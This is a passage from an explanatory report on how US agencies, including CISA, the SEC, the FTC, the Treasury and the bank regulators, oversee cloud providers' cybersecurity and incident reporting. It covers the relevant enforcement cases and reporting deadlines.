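The word "solely" limits this protection considerably. If the FTC learns about the same break-in from a newspaper, a customer or its own investigation, it can act on that information. Customers can still sue over the breach, and the provider's underlying logs are still open to discovery. CIRCIA protects the report and the act of reporting, but a provider with poor security faces about as much legal risk as before.

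### From an information request to a court order

The proposal contains no fine for reporting late or failing to report. CISA would instead put increasing pressure on the company to give it the information:

1. **Request for information.** If CISA has reason to believe that a covered entity failed to report, perhaps because of a news story, it can ask for details and set a deadline. The company cannot appeal.
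2. **Subpoena.** If the company does not answer adequately in time, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, but no sooner than 72 hours after serving the request. The company has seven days to appeal, and the appeal goes to the same director.
3. **Court.** If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue to enforce it. A judge can then punish continued refusal as contempt of court.

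A company has a strong reason to answer CISA's initial information request. Its answer has the same protections as an ordinary report, but information it gives under subpoena does not. CISA can pass subpoenaed material to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company.

Federal contractors that don't comply also risk losing government work, because the director must refer noncompliance that may warrant suspension or debarment to the Homeland Security official who handles such cases. Knowingly making a false statement in a report is a crime. State and local governments, including the school district in the example, would have to report but would not face information requests or subpoenas.

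### How many companies, and at what cost

CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities and cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, according to Jenner & Block. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* puts the combined cost to industry and government at more than $2.6 billion through 2033, and the expected number of reports at more than 200,000.

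The industry figure averages about $4,400 per entity over the whole period, or $400 a year, but costs would vary between entities. CISA expected private-sector spending to exceed $177 million in the second and third years, mainly because hundreds of thousands of organizations would be reading the rule to work out whether it applied to them. Many would never file a report. A large cloud provider would probably have lawyers who already know the rule, and would spend its money on incidents and record-keeping.

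The agency that wrote the rule made these forecasts before anyone had filed a report under it. They also depend on the rule's scope. Dropping the size test would remove many companies and much of the reading cost, but would change little for a provider covered under another criterion.

### Should the rule name cloud providers?

CISA reopened some of these questions in February 2026. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026) announced seven online meetings for March and April, but the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed the next day and did not return until the end of April. CISA eventually held four meetings between June 15 and 18, following the schedule in the Federal Register's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026). The meeting for the information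 technology sector was on the last day. CISA said 1,200 people attended the four meetings.

One topic was whether the final rule should have specific criteria to cover managed service providers or cloud providers "utilizing open-source software", which is software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. CISA also raised possible separate reporting criteria for open-source code and the sites that store it. Using open-source software would be an odd test for cloud providers because practically all of them do. The criterion would either cover the whole industry or require CISA to specify which uses matter.

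The question becomes more important if CISA drops the size test, as many speakers urged. The largest providers would remain covered because they sell to federal agencies. A big private firm that rents graphics processors to AI companies and has no federal customers would be covered only if the privileged-software criterion applied to it. An explicit cloud criterion would settle whether such firms must report.

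Some speakers wanted technology suppliers covered because suppliers know the most about an attack. Clark Hill gives the example of schools, which often use a vendor's software and have little access to the facts when someone breaks into it. These speakers asked for the vendor to report in place of the school, or at least in addition to it. The school would be saved work only if the vendor reported in its place, but CISA would then depend on the vendor to learn which schools were affected and how badly.

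Many more speakers wanted the rule to cover fewer companies. "The rule includes too many companies," said Grant MacIntyre of the Auto Care Association. Speakers at the first meeting also complained about overlapping reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). The roughly 300 written comments on the 2024 proposal had raised mostly similar objections. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the number of companies covered and the risk of flooding CISA with reports of minor incidents among the main objections.

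Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, told CISA that any criteria for cloud providers should depend on "demonstrable impact on covered entities' critical operations". It opposed making the use of open-source software a trigger. It also wanted CISA to say that providers need not file duplicate reports about their customers' systems, and that each covered entity must decide for itself whether to report.

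That would spare the provider in the example from filing on behalf of 120 customers, which the 2024 text did not require anyway. The hospital and the school district would still have to decide for themselves whether to report. A requirement of real harm to critical operations would cut the number of reports if CISA also applied it to the customers. The hospital would then report if it had to turn patients away, but perhaps not if the intruder had only copied some files. CISA would receive fewer trivial reports, but it might miss an intruder who was quietly copying data from dozens of organizations and had not yet damaged anything.

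Observers disagree about how much CISA will change the proposed rule. One industry source told CyberScoop that CISA seemed likely to start with a narrower rule and perhaps expand it later. Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said industry was generally optimistic that CISA would ask for only "a few of the most important pieces of information". Fein and colleagues thought the requirements unlikely to change substantially, since CISA committed to very little at the meetings and mostly asked speakers for precise wording. In late September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The proposal already contains an exception for companies that give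 another federal agency a "substantially similar" report, but in 2024 CISA identified no existing requirement that would qualify.

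## What do the SEC and the FTC require of cloud providers?

A company's report to CISA is confidential, but its report under the SEC's rule is public, so shareholders, customers and the attacker can read it the day it appears. The FTC has no general form for reporting incidents. It usually investigates after something has gone wrong, and relies on what the provider promised and how its customers were harmed.

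### Disclosure within four business days

In 2011 and 2018, the SEC told companies that its general disclosure rules already covered serious cyber risks. When the SEC (2023) adopted specific rules, it argued that companies' disclosures were still too limited and inconsistent for investors to rely on.

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K is the more contested of the new requirements. Public companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Once a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, it has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business. If some of this is still unknown, the company amends the filing later.

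The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from its discovery. To discourage stalling, the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". Suppose a provider detects a break-in on a Monday, spends until Wednesday of the following week working out the damage, and then judges the incident material. It must file by the next Tuesday, 15 days after the discovery. Postponing a board committee's meeting to gain time would count as unreasonable delay, and so would rewriting procedures to slow the decision. A company that knows an intruder took its most valuable data may have to decide before it knows the full extent of the theft.

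The SEC reduced the consequences of filing late. A company that files late can still use a short registration form to raise money quickly, and it has limited protection from fraud claims over the missing filing. That protection does not cover false statements in a filing.

Only the Attorney General can authorize a delay, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days, but only if the risk is to national security. To delay disclosure beyond 120 days, the company would need an exemption from the SEC.

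AT&T used this provision in 2024, after attackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers from its workspace at Snowflake, a cloud data company. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12. Snowflake said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own platform, and that the attackers had used customers' stolen passwords.

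### When a breach is material

The SEC treats an incident as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, or if news of it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. This test comes from Supreme Court cases about shareholders and does not directly measure harm to anyone else, so a breach can be a disaster for a cloud provider's customers and still be immaterial to the provider.

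In the earlier example, a stolen password let an intruder into 300 customers' servers. Suppose the provider belongs to a listed company with $300 billion in yearly revenue, and the investigation, compensation and lost business cost it $150 million. That is 0.05% of its revenue, but the hospital whose patient records the intruder copied might deal with the consequences for years. For a cloud software firm with $400 million in yearly revenue, the same cost would be more than a third of that revenue, and the firm could hardly call the incident immaterial.

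The large provider cannot stop at that calculation, because the SEC deliberately set no numerical threshold. Damage to reputation or customer relationships can also make an incident material, as can the prospect of lawsuits and investigations. If the theft made big customers doubt that the provider could keep each customer's data separate, investors might care far more about that doubt than about the $150 million.

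Customers that are listed companies must decide for themselves whether an incident is material. The SEC refused to exempt incidents on rented systems, reasoning that investors would not view a serious breach as immaterial just because the data was on another firm's servers. Depending on the facts, the provider, the customer, both or neither may have to disclose. The bank in the example, whose mobile app the intruder wiped out, might have to file if it is listed. If the provider decided that the incident was immaterial, investors might learn of it only from the bank. The nonprofit hospital and the public school district have no shareholders, so neither would file with the SEC.

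Companies can also disclose voluntarily, as Microsoft did in January 2024 for a breach it had not determined to be material. SEC staff have since asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, the form's heading for other events, so that investors can take an Item 1.05 filing as a sign of a material incident.

### The annual description

The other main requirement is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for what companies must put in their filings. Each year a listed company must describe how it assesses and manages material cyber risks, how its board oversees them, and what part its managers play. It must also say whether those risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise.

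Item 106 requires companies to describe their cybersecurity processes, "if any", but sets no minimum standard of security. A provider with no processes could comply by saying so, though few would want to. Companies must also disclose whether they have a process for overseeing the cyber risks of outside suppliers. This gives listed companies that rent cloud services a reason to question their providers, even those that are privately held.

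### The SolarWinds case

The SEC's most ambitious cybersecurity lawsuit, against SolarWinds, concerned events before the 2023 rules, so the agency relied on older laws. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had planted a vulnerability in its main product, Orion, exposing up to 18,000 customers. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security.

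A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) describe the ruling in detail in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*. They practice at Sullivan & Cromwell, which had filed a brief supporting the company's motion.

The one claim that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. In it, the company promised tight control over employees' access and strong passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave out administrator access almost indiscriminately and had a server with the password "solarwinds123". SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, but the judge replied that false statements on a public website can support a securities-fraud claim regardless of their intended audience. A listed cloud provider can therefore face action by the SEC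 as well as the FTC over false claims on its sales pages.

The judge rejected the SEC's attempt to regulate security itself. Federal law requires listed companies to keep "internal accounting controls" over access to their assets. The SEC argued that a company's network and source code were assets, so poor cybersecurity broke this law. The judge wrote that this reading would let the SEC regulate "the selection of padlocks for storage sheds", and he limited the law to financial accounting. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but it was the first on the question, and it left the SEC with little authority over security beyond regulating what companies say about it.

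The rest of the case never reached a verdict. In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had settled in principle, but on November 20 they agreed to dismiss the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not explain what had changed since July.

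The SEC has had more success with narrower cases. In October 2024 Mimecast, which sells cloud-based email security, paid $990,000 to settle charges that it had played down how badly the same Russian campaign had affected it. Lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinize cybersecurity disclosures after the SolarWinds dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026).

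### Does early disclosure help attackers?

Before the SEC adopted its 2023 rules, companies told it that disclosing a breach early would be dangerous. An intruder who reads that the victim has noticed the breach may hide better or do more damage before being locked out. Other attackers may start looking for the same weakness. This second danger is greater in cloud computing, because a flaw at one provider can expose many companies.

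Criminals have also tried to use the rule as leverage. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, which sells cloud software to lenders, had failed to disclose the gang's attack on it. Companies did not yet have to comply with the rule, so the complaint had no legal basis, but it showed how a gang might put extra pressure on a victim to pay.

The SEC responded by reducing what a company must disclose. Under the final rule, a company does not have to say whether the incident is continuing or whether it has fixed the problem, and it can leave out technical details that would impede its response. The SEC added that secrecy can also do harm, because employees or the attackers can trade on the news before other investors hear it.

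This addresses the fear that filings would give attackers a road map, but it does less to address the fear of tipping them off, since the filing itself reveals that the company knows about the incident. The SEC accepted that some of this risk remained and judged that investors' need for timely information justified it. The Attorney General's power to delay filings is little help to most victims, because harm to the company alone is not a ground for using it.

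### Attempts to repeal the rules

In May 2025 five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They got a broader chance to seek changes to disclosure rules in January 2026, when SEC chairman Paul Atkins extended a review of executive-pay disclosure to the rest of Regulation S-K. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked the public how to stop the regulation from requiring companies to disclose immaterial information.

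The same associations then asked the SEC to rescind Item 106 as well. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), which all five signed, argues that the SEC singles out cybersecurity over other risks that may matter more. It also says banks already give their regulators better information in confidence, and that naming the officers responsible for security helps criminals impersonate them.

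In its letter, SIFMA complains that companies' Item 106 descriptions have become so similar that investors learn little from them, but also claims that they reveal enough operational detail to help attackers. The first complaint is stronger, because text too generic to inform an investor is unlikely to help a skilled hacker much, though both could be true of a few details, such as officers' names.

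The associations say that investors would still be protected after repeal, because companies would still have to disclose material incidents under the general rules. They also blame Item 1.05 for premature filings that invite shareholder lawsuits, according to a summary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. But the SEC adopted the 2023 rules because it thought the general rules were not producing timely, consistent disclosure.

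If the SEC keeps the rules, the associations want a narrower definition of "cybersecurity incident", closer to the one bank regulators use. They would delete the phrase "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", because the SEC never specified how closely related the events must be or over what period.

Their campaign had not led to a repeal by November 2026. The SEC (2026) proposed changes to disclosure rules that month, but those changes concerned the pay of executives and directors.

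### How the FTC makes security a duty

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It doesn't mention computers, and Congress has never passed a general data-security law for the FTC to enforce, so the FTC has applied this prohibition to companies case by case.

A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A provider that has weak security but makes no promises about it may avoid a charge of deception, but the FTC can still treat the weak security as unfair.

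Most companies settle with the FTC by agreeing to a consent order, which sets out what the company must do from then on. The FTC issues the proposed order together with a complaint. As it explained in its GoDaddy notice, it then takes comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final or withdraw from the agreement. The order binds only the company that signed it, but lawyers for other companies read both documents because they are among the best available guides to what the FTC considers unreasonable.

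### GoDaddy

GoDaddy is one of the world's largest website-hosting companies, with about five million hosting customers. Some of them rent servers that they manage themselves, much as they would from an IaaS provider. Others, typically small businesses, use "shared hosting", in which GoDaddy maintains the operating system and website software. The FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint* focuses on shared hosting, where GoDaddy had the most control.

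GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security" and a team that watched over customers' websites around the clock. According to the FTC, GoDaddy's staff reviewed the logs of one major hosting service only occasionally and by hand until 2020. Some logs were gone after seven days. In the fall of 2019, 30,000 of the company's shared hosting servers ran operating systems that no longer received security fixes from their makers.

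GoDaddy had also connected its shared hosting to servers that customers managed themselves. A customer who secured their own server poorly could therefore put a small business on shared hosting at risk, and an intruder did cross from one environment to the other. Between 2019 and December 2022, intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites and data. GoDaddy told investors in November 2021 that one of these breaches had exposed up to 1.2 million of its WordPress hosting customers.

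The FTC alleged that GoDaddy violated Section 5's bans on both deceptive and unfair practices. It called the company's advertising deceptive and its weak security unfair, since customers could not inspect or repair its servers. GoDaddy settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The FTC announced the case in January 2025 and finalized the order that May. The table pairs some of the alleged failures with the order's terms, as described in teiss' *FTC finalizes security order against GoDaddy over data breach failures* and by the law firm ZwillGen.

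| What the FTC alleged | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| GoDaddy had no central way to track whether its servers had the latest security fixes | A formal system for managing software updates |
| Employees with administrator access could log in with only a password until after a breach in March 2020 | Multi-factor authentication for employees, contractors and customers who use the hosting tools |
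| An internal tool that retrieved customers' passwords accepted unencrypted connections until February 2022 | Encrypted connections for all such tools |
| GoDaddy had hired testers to try to break into each part of shared hosting only once since 2015 | Tests of its safeguards, including attempted break-ins, at least every 12 months |
| GoDaddy took over a European hosting company's outdated servers | A check of any acquired company's security before connecting its systems |

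GoDaddy had 90 days to set up its security program, according to TechRadar's *FTC tells GoDaddy to shape up and secure its hosting services*. According to the FTC's summary of the terms, an independent assessor must review the program at the start and then every two years for 20 years. A senior executive must certify compliance every year, and GoDaddy must report breaches of customer data to the FTC within 10 days.

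GoDaddy paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first violation of Section 5. But a company that breaks a final order can be fined, and when GoDaddy's order took effect, the maximum was $53,088 per violation. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a single failure that lasted a year could in theory cost $19.4 million, and several at once could cost much more. A court or a settlement sets the actual penalty. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had violated a 2011 order.

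### Blackbaud

Blackbaud sells cloud software that charities, schools and hospitals use to keep records on donors. In February 2020 an intruder logged in with one customer's password, moved into other customers' data and stayed undetected for about three months. The breach affected about 13,000 organizations. Blackbaud paid a ransom of 24 bitcoin in return for the intruder's promise to delete the data.

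Both agencies brought cases over what Blackbaud said afterward. In July 2020 it told customers that the intruder had not accessed bank details or Social Security numbers. Its staff learned within weeks that this was wrong, but Blackbaud did not correct it until the fall. In March 2023 it paid $3 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled shareholders by leaving the theft of this data out of a quarterly report. The FTC's 2024 complaint covered the misleading notice to customers, Blackbaud's weak security, and its practice of keeping data, including records of former customers, for years longer than it needed.

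Before the Blackbaud case, the FTC had not treated holding on to data as an unfair practice in its own right. Its order requires Blackbaud to delete data it does not need and to publish a schedule for deleting the rest. This is probably the most important part of the case for a provider deciding what to collect about its own customers, because keeping old records can break the law even when the company had a good reason to collect them.

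### What the LabMD ruling limits

GoDaddy's order is so specific partly because the FTC lost a court case over a less specific one. An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. LabMD appealed, and in 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order.

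The court assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice. But it objected that the order didn't prohibit any specific conduct. If the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, a judge would have to decide what "reasonable" security meant with almost no guidance from the order. The FTC has since written more precise orders. For example, it required GoDaddy's employees to use multi-factor authentication, and a judge can easily tell whether they do.

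The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A national cloud provider does business in all of them, so it can appeal to the Eleventh Circuit and rely on the ruling. A company that signs a consent order gives up its right to appeal, so the ruling mainly helps companies that are willing to contest an order in court or threaten to do so.

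### The Safeguards Rule and cloud contracts

The FTC's Safeguards Rule, issued under a 1999 banking law, sets detailed security requirements for financial businesses that bank regulators do not supervise, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. These businesses must encrypt customer information, use multi-factor authentication or something equally secure, and put a qualified person in charge of security, with some exemptions for the smallest firms.

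The rule affects cloud providers through these customers. A mortgage broker that keeps loan files on a rented server must choose a provider capable of protecting them, require that protection in the contract, and periodically reassess the provider. Large providers rarely negotiate with a small broker, so the broker has to judge whether their standard terms and an auditor's report are enough. Since May 2024 the broker must also notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers without authorization, so it has good reason to want a contract that requires the provider to report breaches promptly.

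The legal risk stays mostly with the financial firm. In 2020 the FTC charged Ascension, a Texas company that analyzes mortgage data, after one of its suppliers left tens of thousands of borrowers' documents on an unprotected cloud server. The FTC alleged that Ascension had not properly checked the supplier. It did not accuse the cloud provider, which had rented out the storage that the supplier misconfigured.

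### Current enforcement

The FTC has continued to bring data-security cases since the change of administration in January 2025. It voted 3–0 to finalize the GoDaddy order, although one commissioner dissented from one count of the complaint. In December 2025 it announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, which sells cloud software to schools. An intruder had used a former employee's login, more than three years after the employee left, to copy data on about 10 million students.

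The FTC brought only roughly 90 data-security cases between 2002 and 2023, or about four a year for the entire economy, so a provider with mediocre security is much more likely to face a customer complaint than an FTC case.

### Neither agency requires customer verification

The SEC tells every publicly listed provider in advance what it must disclose and when, but lets it decide how much security to have. A provider with poor security could satisfy the SEC by describing that security honestly. The FTC could still call the same security unfair and dictate how employees log in, but it mostly acts after customers have been harmed. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy's failures went back to 2018, and its order became final seven years after that.

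Neither the SEC's 2023 rules nor Section 5 expressly requires a provider to verify who its customers are. Item 106 covers risks from suppliers but not from customers. None of the eight failures in the FTC's complaint against GoDaddy concerns who was renting its servers. The order requires GoDaddy to make customers prove that they are entitled to use an account, but the company must offer at least one method that does not require a phone number. The Blackbaud intruder used a genuine customer's password, so checking identities when accounts were opened would not have stopped the intrusion.

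A provider can create such a duty for itself by making a promise. If it advertises that it screens every customer and then doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. If the provider is publicly traded and the claim matters to investors, the SEC may also bring a case, as it did over security claims on SolarWinds' website.

The FTC has also occasionally used Section 5 against services that criminals relied on. In 2009 it persuaded a court to order the disconnection of 3FN, a hosting company that it accused of knowingly serving spammers and distributors of malicious software. The following year a federal appeals court upheld its case against Qchex, a website that created and sent checks without properly verifying that its users could draw on the accounts they named. The court found this practice unfair even though other people committed the fraud.

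Qchex is the closer precedent for customer verification, because the company's fault was failing to verify. But Qchex produced the bad checks itself and had received many complaints about fraud. A cloud provider rents out a general-purpose machine that most customers use lawfully, and it may have no warning about a customer who doesn't. The FTC would have to show that lax verification at sign-up was likely to cause substantial harm, and that the benefits of letting people open accounts quickly did not outweigh that harm. Even if the FTC won, its order would bind only that provider.

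## How do the Treasury and bank regulators oversee cloud providers?

Bank regulators care about whether a cloud provider keeps running, which the SEC and the FTC mostly leave aside. An outage can stop a bank's payments even if nobody has stolen any data.

The Treasury Department has studied this risk at length, but its studies are not binding. The binding powers belong mainly to three bank regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC is part of the Treasury but supervises banks under its own legal authority.

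| Measure | Content | Binding on cloud providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury cloud report (2023) | Findings on how financial firms use the cloud | No |
| Steering group documents (2024) | Guidance and shared vocabulary | No |
| Security guidelines for banks | Banks must vet suppliers, write security into contracts and monitor the results | Only through those contracts |
| Bank Service Company Act (1962) | Regulators may examine services that outside firms perform for banks | Yes, for those services |
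| Incident-notification rule (2021) | Banks tell regulators about serious incidents; suppliers tell banks | Yes, if they perform covered services |
| Designation under the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Federal Reserve supervision of a systemically important firm | It would be, but regulators have never designated a cloud provider |

### The Treasury's 2023 study

The U.S. Treasury published *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* in February 2023. A working group of federal and state financial regulators helped the department review the law and existing research. Officials also spoke with about 50 outside organizations, including JPMorgan Chase, several small banks, Amazon and Microsoft. These conversations were off the record, and the Treasury often reported that "some" institutions had a problem without giving a number, so the study is better evidence that the problems exist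 than of how common they are.

It named six challenges:

- **Information.** Some institutions did not know how many data centers they relied on until their provider had an incident. Providers answered that repeated physical inspections add little security and are hard to accommodate.
- **Skills and tools.** Customers' own mistakes in setting up cloud services cause many security incidents, and small banks struggle to hire people who can prevent them.
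- **Outages.** A bank can spread its systems across several of a provider's regions, at extra cost. No institution told the Treasury that it could run its core operations on several providers' clouds at once.
- **Concentration.** Many institutions depend on the same few providers.
- **Contracts.** One early customer received a draft contract that would have let the provider end the service without notice. It eventually negotiated a notice period.
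- **Foreign rules.** Some global banks said that differences between countries made it practically impossible to use the cloud in the same way everywhere.

According to the contract findings, some institutions thought American firms had more trouble than European ones getting the right to audit a provider, because European guidelines require banks to have that right. A rule that binds only the bank can thus strengthen its bargaining position, since the provider has to accept the term or lose a whole class of customers.

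### Concentration in a few providers

Amazon took nearly 39% of worldwide IaaS revenue in 2021, Microsoft 21% and Google 7%, according to figures the Treasury cited. A failure at one of them could disrupt many banks at once. Some of those banks might depend on that provider only because their software supplier does.

The danger of concentration depends on what each bank runs on the rented machines. Losing payments is an emergency, but a bank can go a day without staff training videos with little trouble. The Treasury did not conclude that concentration was dangerous in itself. Large providers can spend more on security and quickly repair a newly discovered flaw for all their customers.

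The most important question the Treasury raised was how heavily the financial sector depended on the same cloud providers, and it said the government lacked the data to answer it. Financial firms and regulators had no common definition of a "critical" use of the cloud and no reliable measure of concentration. The agencies also had different legal powers to collect information, so none of them could get data on the whole sector.

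Regulators are still asking firms for basic information. In September 2026 New York's financial regulator told firms to find out where several of their critical functions depend on one provider. Pape (2026) reported in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the regulator had not asked for this in its earlier guidance on suppliers.

### The steering group and what became of it

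The Treasury launched a Cloud Executive Steering Group in May 2023 to work on these problems. Its five co-chairs were a Treasury assistant secretary, the acting head of the OCC, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and executives from PNC and Mastercard. *U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group* (2023) listed six objectives. Most concerned good practice and shared information, but one was to determine whether regulators' existing powers over cloud providers were sufficient.

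The group published its main documents in July 2024, including a roadmap for moving to the cloud, advice on managing suppliers, and an assessment of existing oversight powers, according to FedScoop's *Treasury group unveils guidance for financial sector on cloud adoption*. Officials aimed much of the material at small banks. Todd Conklin, a Treasury official, said suppliers had "forced" some of them into the cloud before they were ready, while some large banks had hundreds of cloud specialists and could move at their own pace.

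Neither these documents nor the 2023 report created binding duties for providers. The U.S. Treasury's *Shared Cloud Lexicon*, which defines common terms, states that its use is voluntary and that it is not meant for interpreting regulations or contracts. A small bank can use the group's advice in a negotiation, but a provider can refuse every suggestion without breaking a rule. The Treasury does have binding powers that affect cloud providers in other areas, including sanctions and its part in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, but none of those came from this work.

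The question about oversight powers also remained open. At the event announcing the documents, CFPB director Rohit Chopra was still asking whether regulators needed to "enhance some of the regulations" for big cloud providers (*Remarks by CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*).

The work then seems to have faded. The U.S. Treasury (2024) promised further papers that year on concentration and on coordinating the response to cloud incidents, but neither appears to have come out. All three government co-chairs had left office by February 2025. In March 2026 the Treasury and the staff of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of financial regulators, started another partnership with industry, on AI in finance (Collins, 2026, *Treasury Introduces Private-Public Initiative to Advance Secure AI Adoption Across Financial Institutions*). The partnership may cover the same questions, since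 banks run much of their AI on rented servers, but it does not replace the promised papers.

### What bank examiners may inspect

The Bank Service Company Act lets the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC examine and regulate certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank, to the same extent as if the bank did the work on its own premises. The Act lists clerical jobs such as posting interest, but it also covers "similar functions", and regulators apply it to data processing. In 2019 a senior Federal Reserve lawyer said the agency believed it could examine technology companies that supply banks, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*.

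The power covers only the services a provider performs for banks. An examiner can ask about the servers behind a bank's payments, but the Act gives no authority over servers that the same provider rents to a game studio. The two sets of servers may share buildings, staff and software, so examining the bank's servers probably reveals a good deal about the others too. It would not normally reveal who the provider's other customers are. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, but that duty does not pass to the companies that rent servers to banks.

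Other financial regulators have weaker powers. The National Credit Union Administration could examine credit unions' suppliers to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, but that authority expired in 2001. If a bank and a credit union ran the same software in the same data center, only the bank's regulator would have statutory power to inspect the service. The credit union's regulator could rely on any audit rights in the contract, but some agencies told the Treasury that these may work less well than statutory power.

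Banks must notify their regulator of certain service contracts within 30 days. Those notices could help the agencies map which banks depend on which providers, but the law requires banks to report only that the relationship exists, not how much harm a provider's failure would cause.

Regulators decide case by case which suppliers to examine, based on how critical the service is, how many banks use it and how risky it seems. Client banks can see part of the resulting report. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012), the agencies may not charge the supplier for the examination.

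### How often have they examined one?

The one well-documented examination in the public record took place in April 2019, when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, mainly to look at its resilience and backup systems. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes a 2019 visit to Amazon as the first formal examination of a cloud provider.

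Most of the public detail comes from a report in The Wall Street Journal. An Amazon employee escorted the examiners, who could read certain documents on company laptops but could not take anything with them, according to PYMNTS. When the regulators later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how they would store them, who would see them and for how long, according to Banking Dive's summary. Amazon had some reason for caution, because a description of its defenses would help an attacker. But the Act is supposed to put a supplier's work under the same oversight as the bank's own, and a bank could hardly have treated its examiner that way.

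Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee was stealing data on about 106 million Capital One customers and applicants from Amazon's cloud. The examiners came from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch, which also oversaw Capital One, but they apparently did not know about the theft, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. It would be unfair to make too much of this, since Capital One had not discovered the theft either, and its own misconfigured system had let the intruder in. In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million for failing to manage its move to the cloud properly, but it did not fine Amazon.

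Regulators have probably carried out more examinations since. The Federal Reserve planned to hire staff for them, and the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2023) said the agencies had gained expertise by examining cloud providers. But the agencies keep examination reports confidential and do not appear to publish a count, so an outsider cannot tell whether examiners visit the largest providers every year or have barely returned. By contrast, the FDIC alone reported 1,271 examinations of banks' technology in 2021.

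### Notice within 36 hours

The incident-notification rule, which the three regulators adopted in November 2021, places separate duties on banks and their suppliers. A bank must notify its main federal regulator of a serious incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. An incident is serious if, for example, it has stopped, or is reasonably likely to stop, a material share of customers from using the bank's services. The bank can give notice by telephone or email.

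A federal rule requires suppliers that perform services covered by the Bank Service Company Act to notify each affected bank as soon as possible after determining that an incident has materially disrupted those services for at least four hours, or probably will. The rule took full effect on May 1, 2022, and sets no deadline in hours for this notice.

In the earlier example of the stolen password, the intruder deleted the servers behind a bank's mobile app. The provider would have to alert that bank promptly if the disruption was likely to last four hours. If the bank concluded at 6 p.m. on Monday that the incident was serious, it would have until 6 a.m. on Wednesday to tell its regulator. This rule would not require the provider to alert the hospital whose patient records the intruder copied, even though the hospital's loss might be worse.

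An incident under the rule must cause actual harm to a system or its information, but it does not require an attacker, so a faulty software update can qualify. Covering accidents is unusual among the incident-reporting duties that cloud providers face. FedRAMP does not treat an outage that leaves federal data intact as a reportable incident, and CISA's pending rule is probably limited to events that someone caused without lawful authority.

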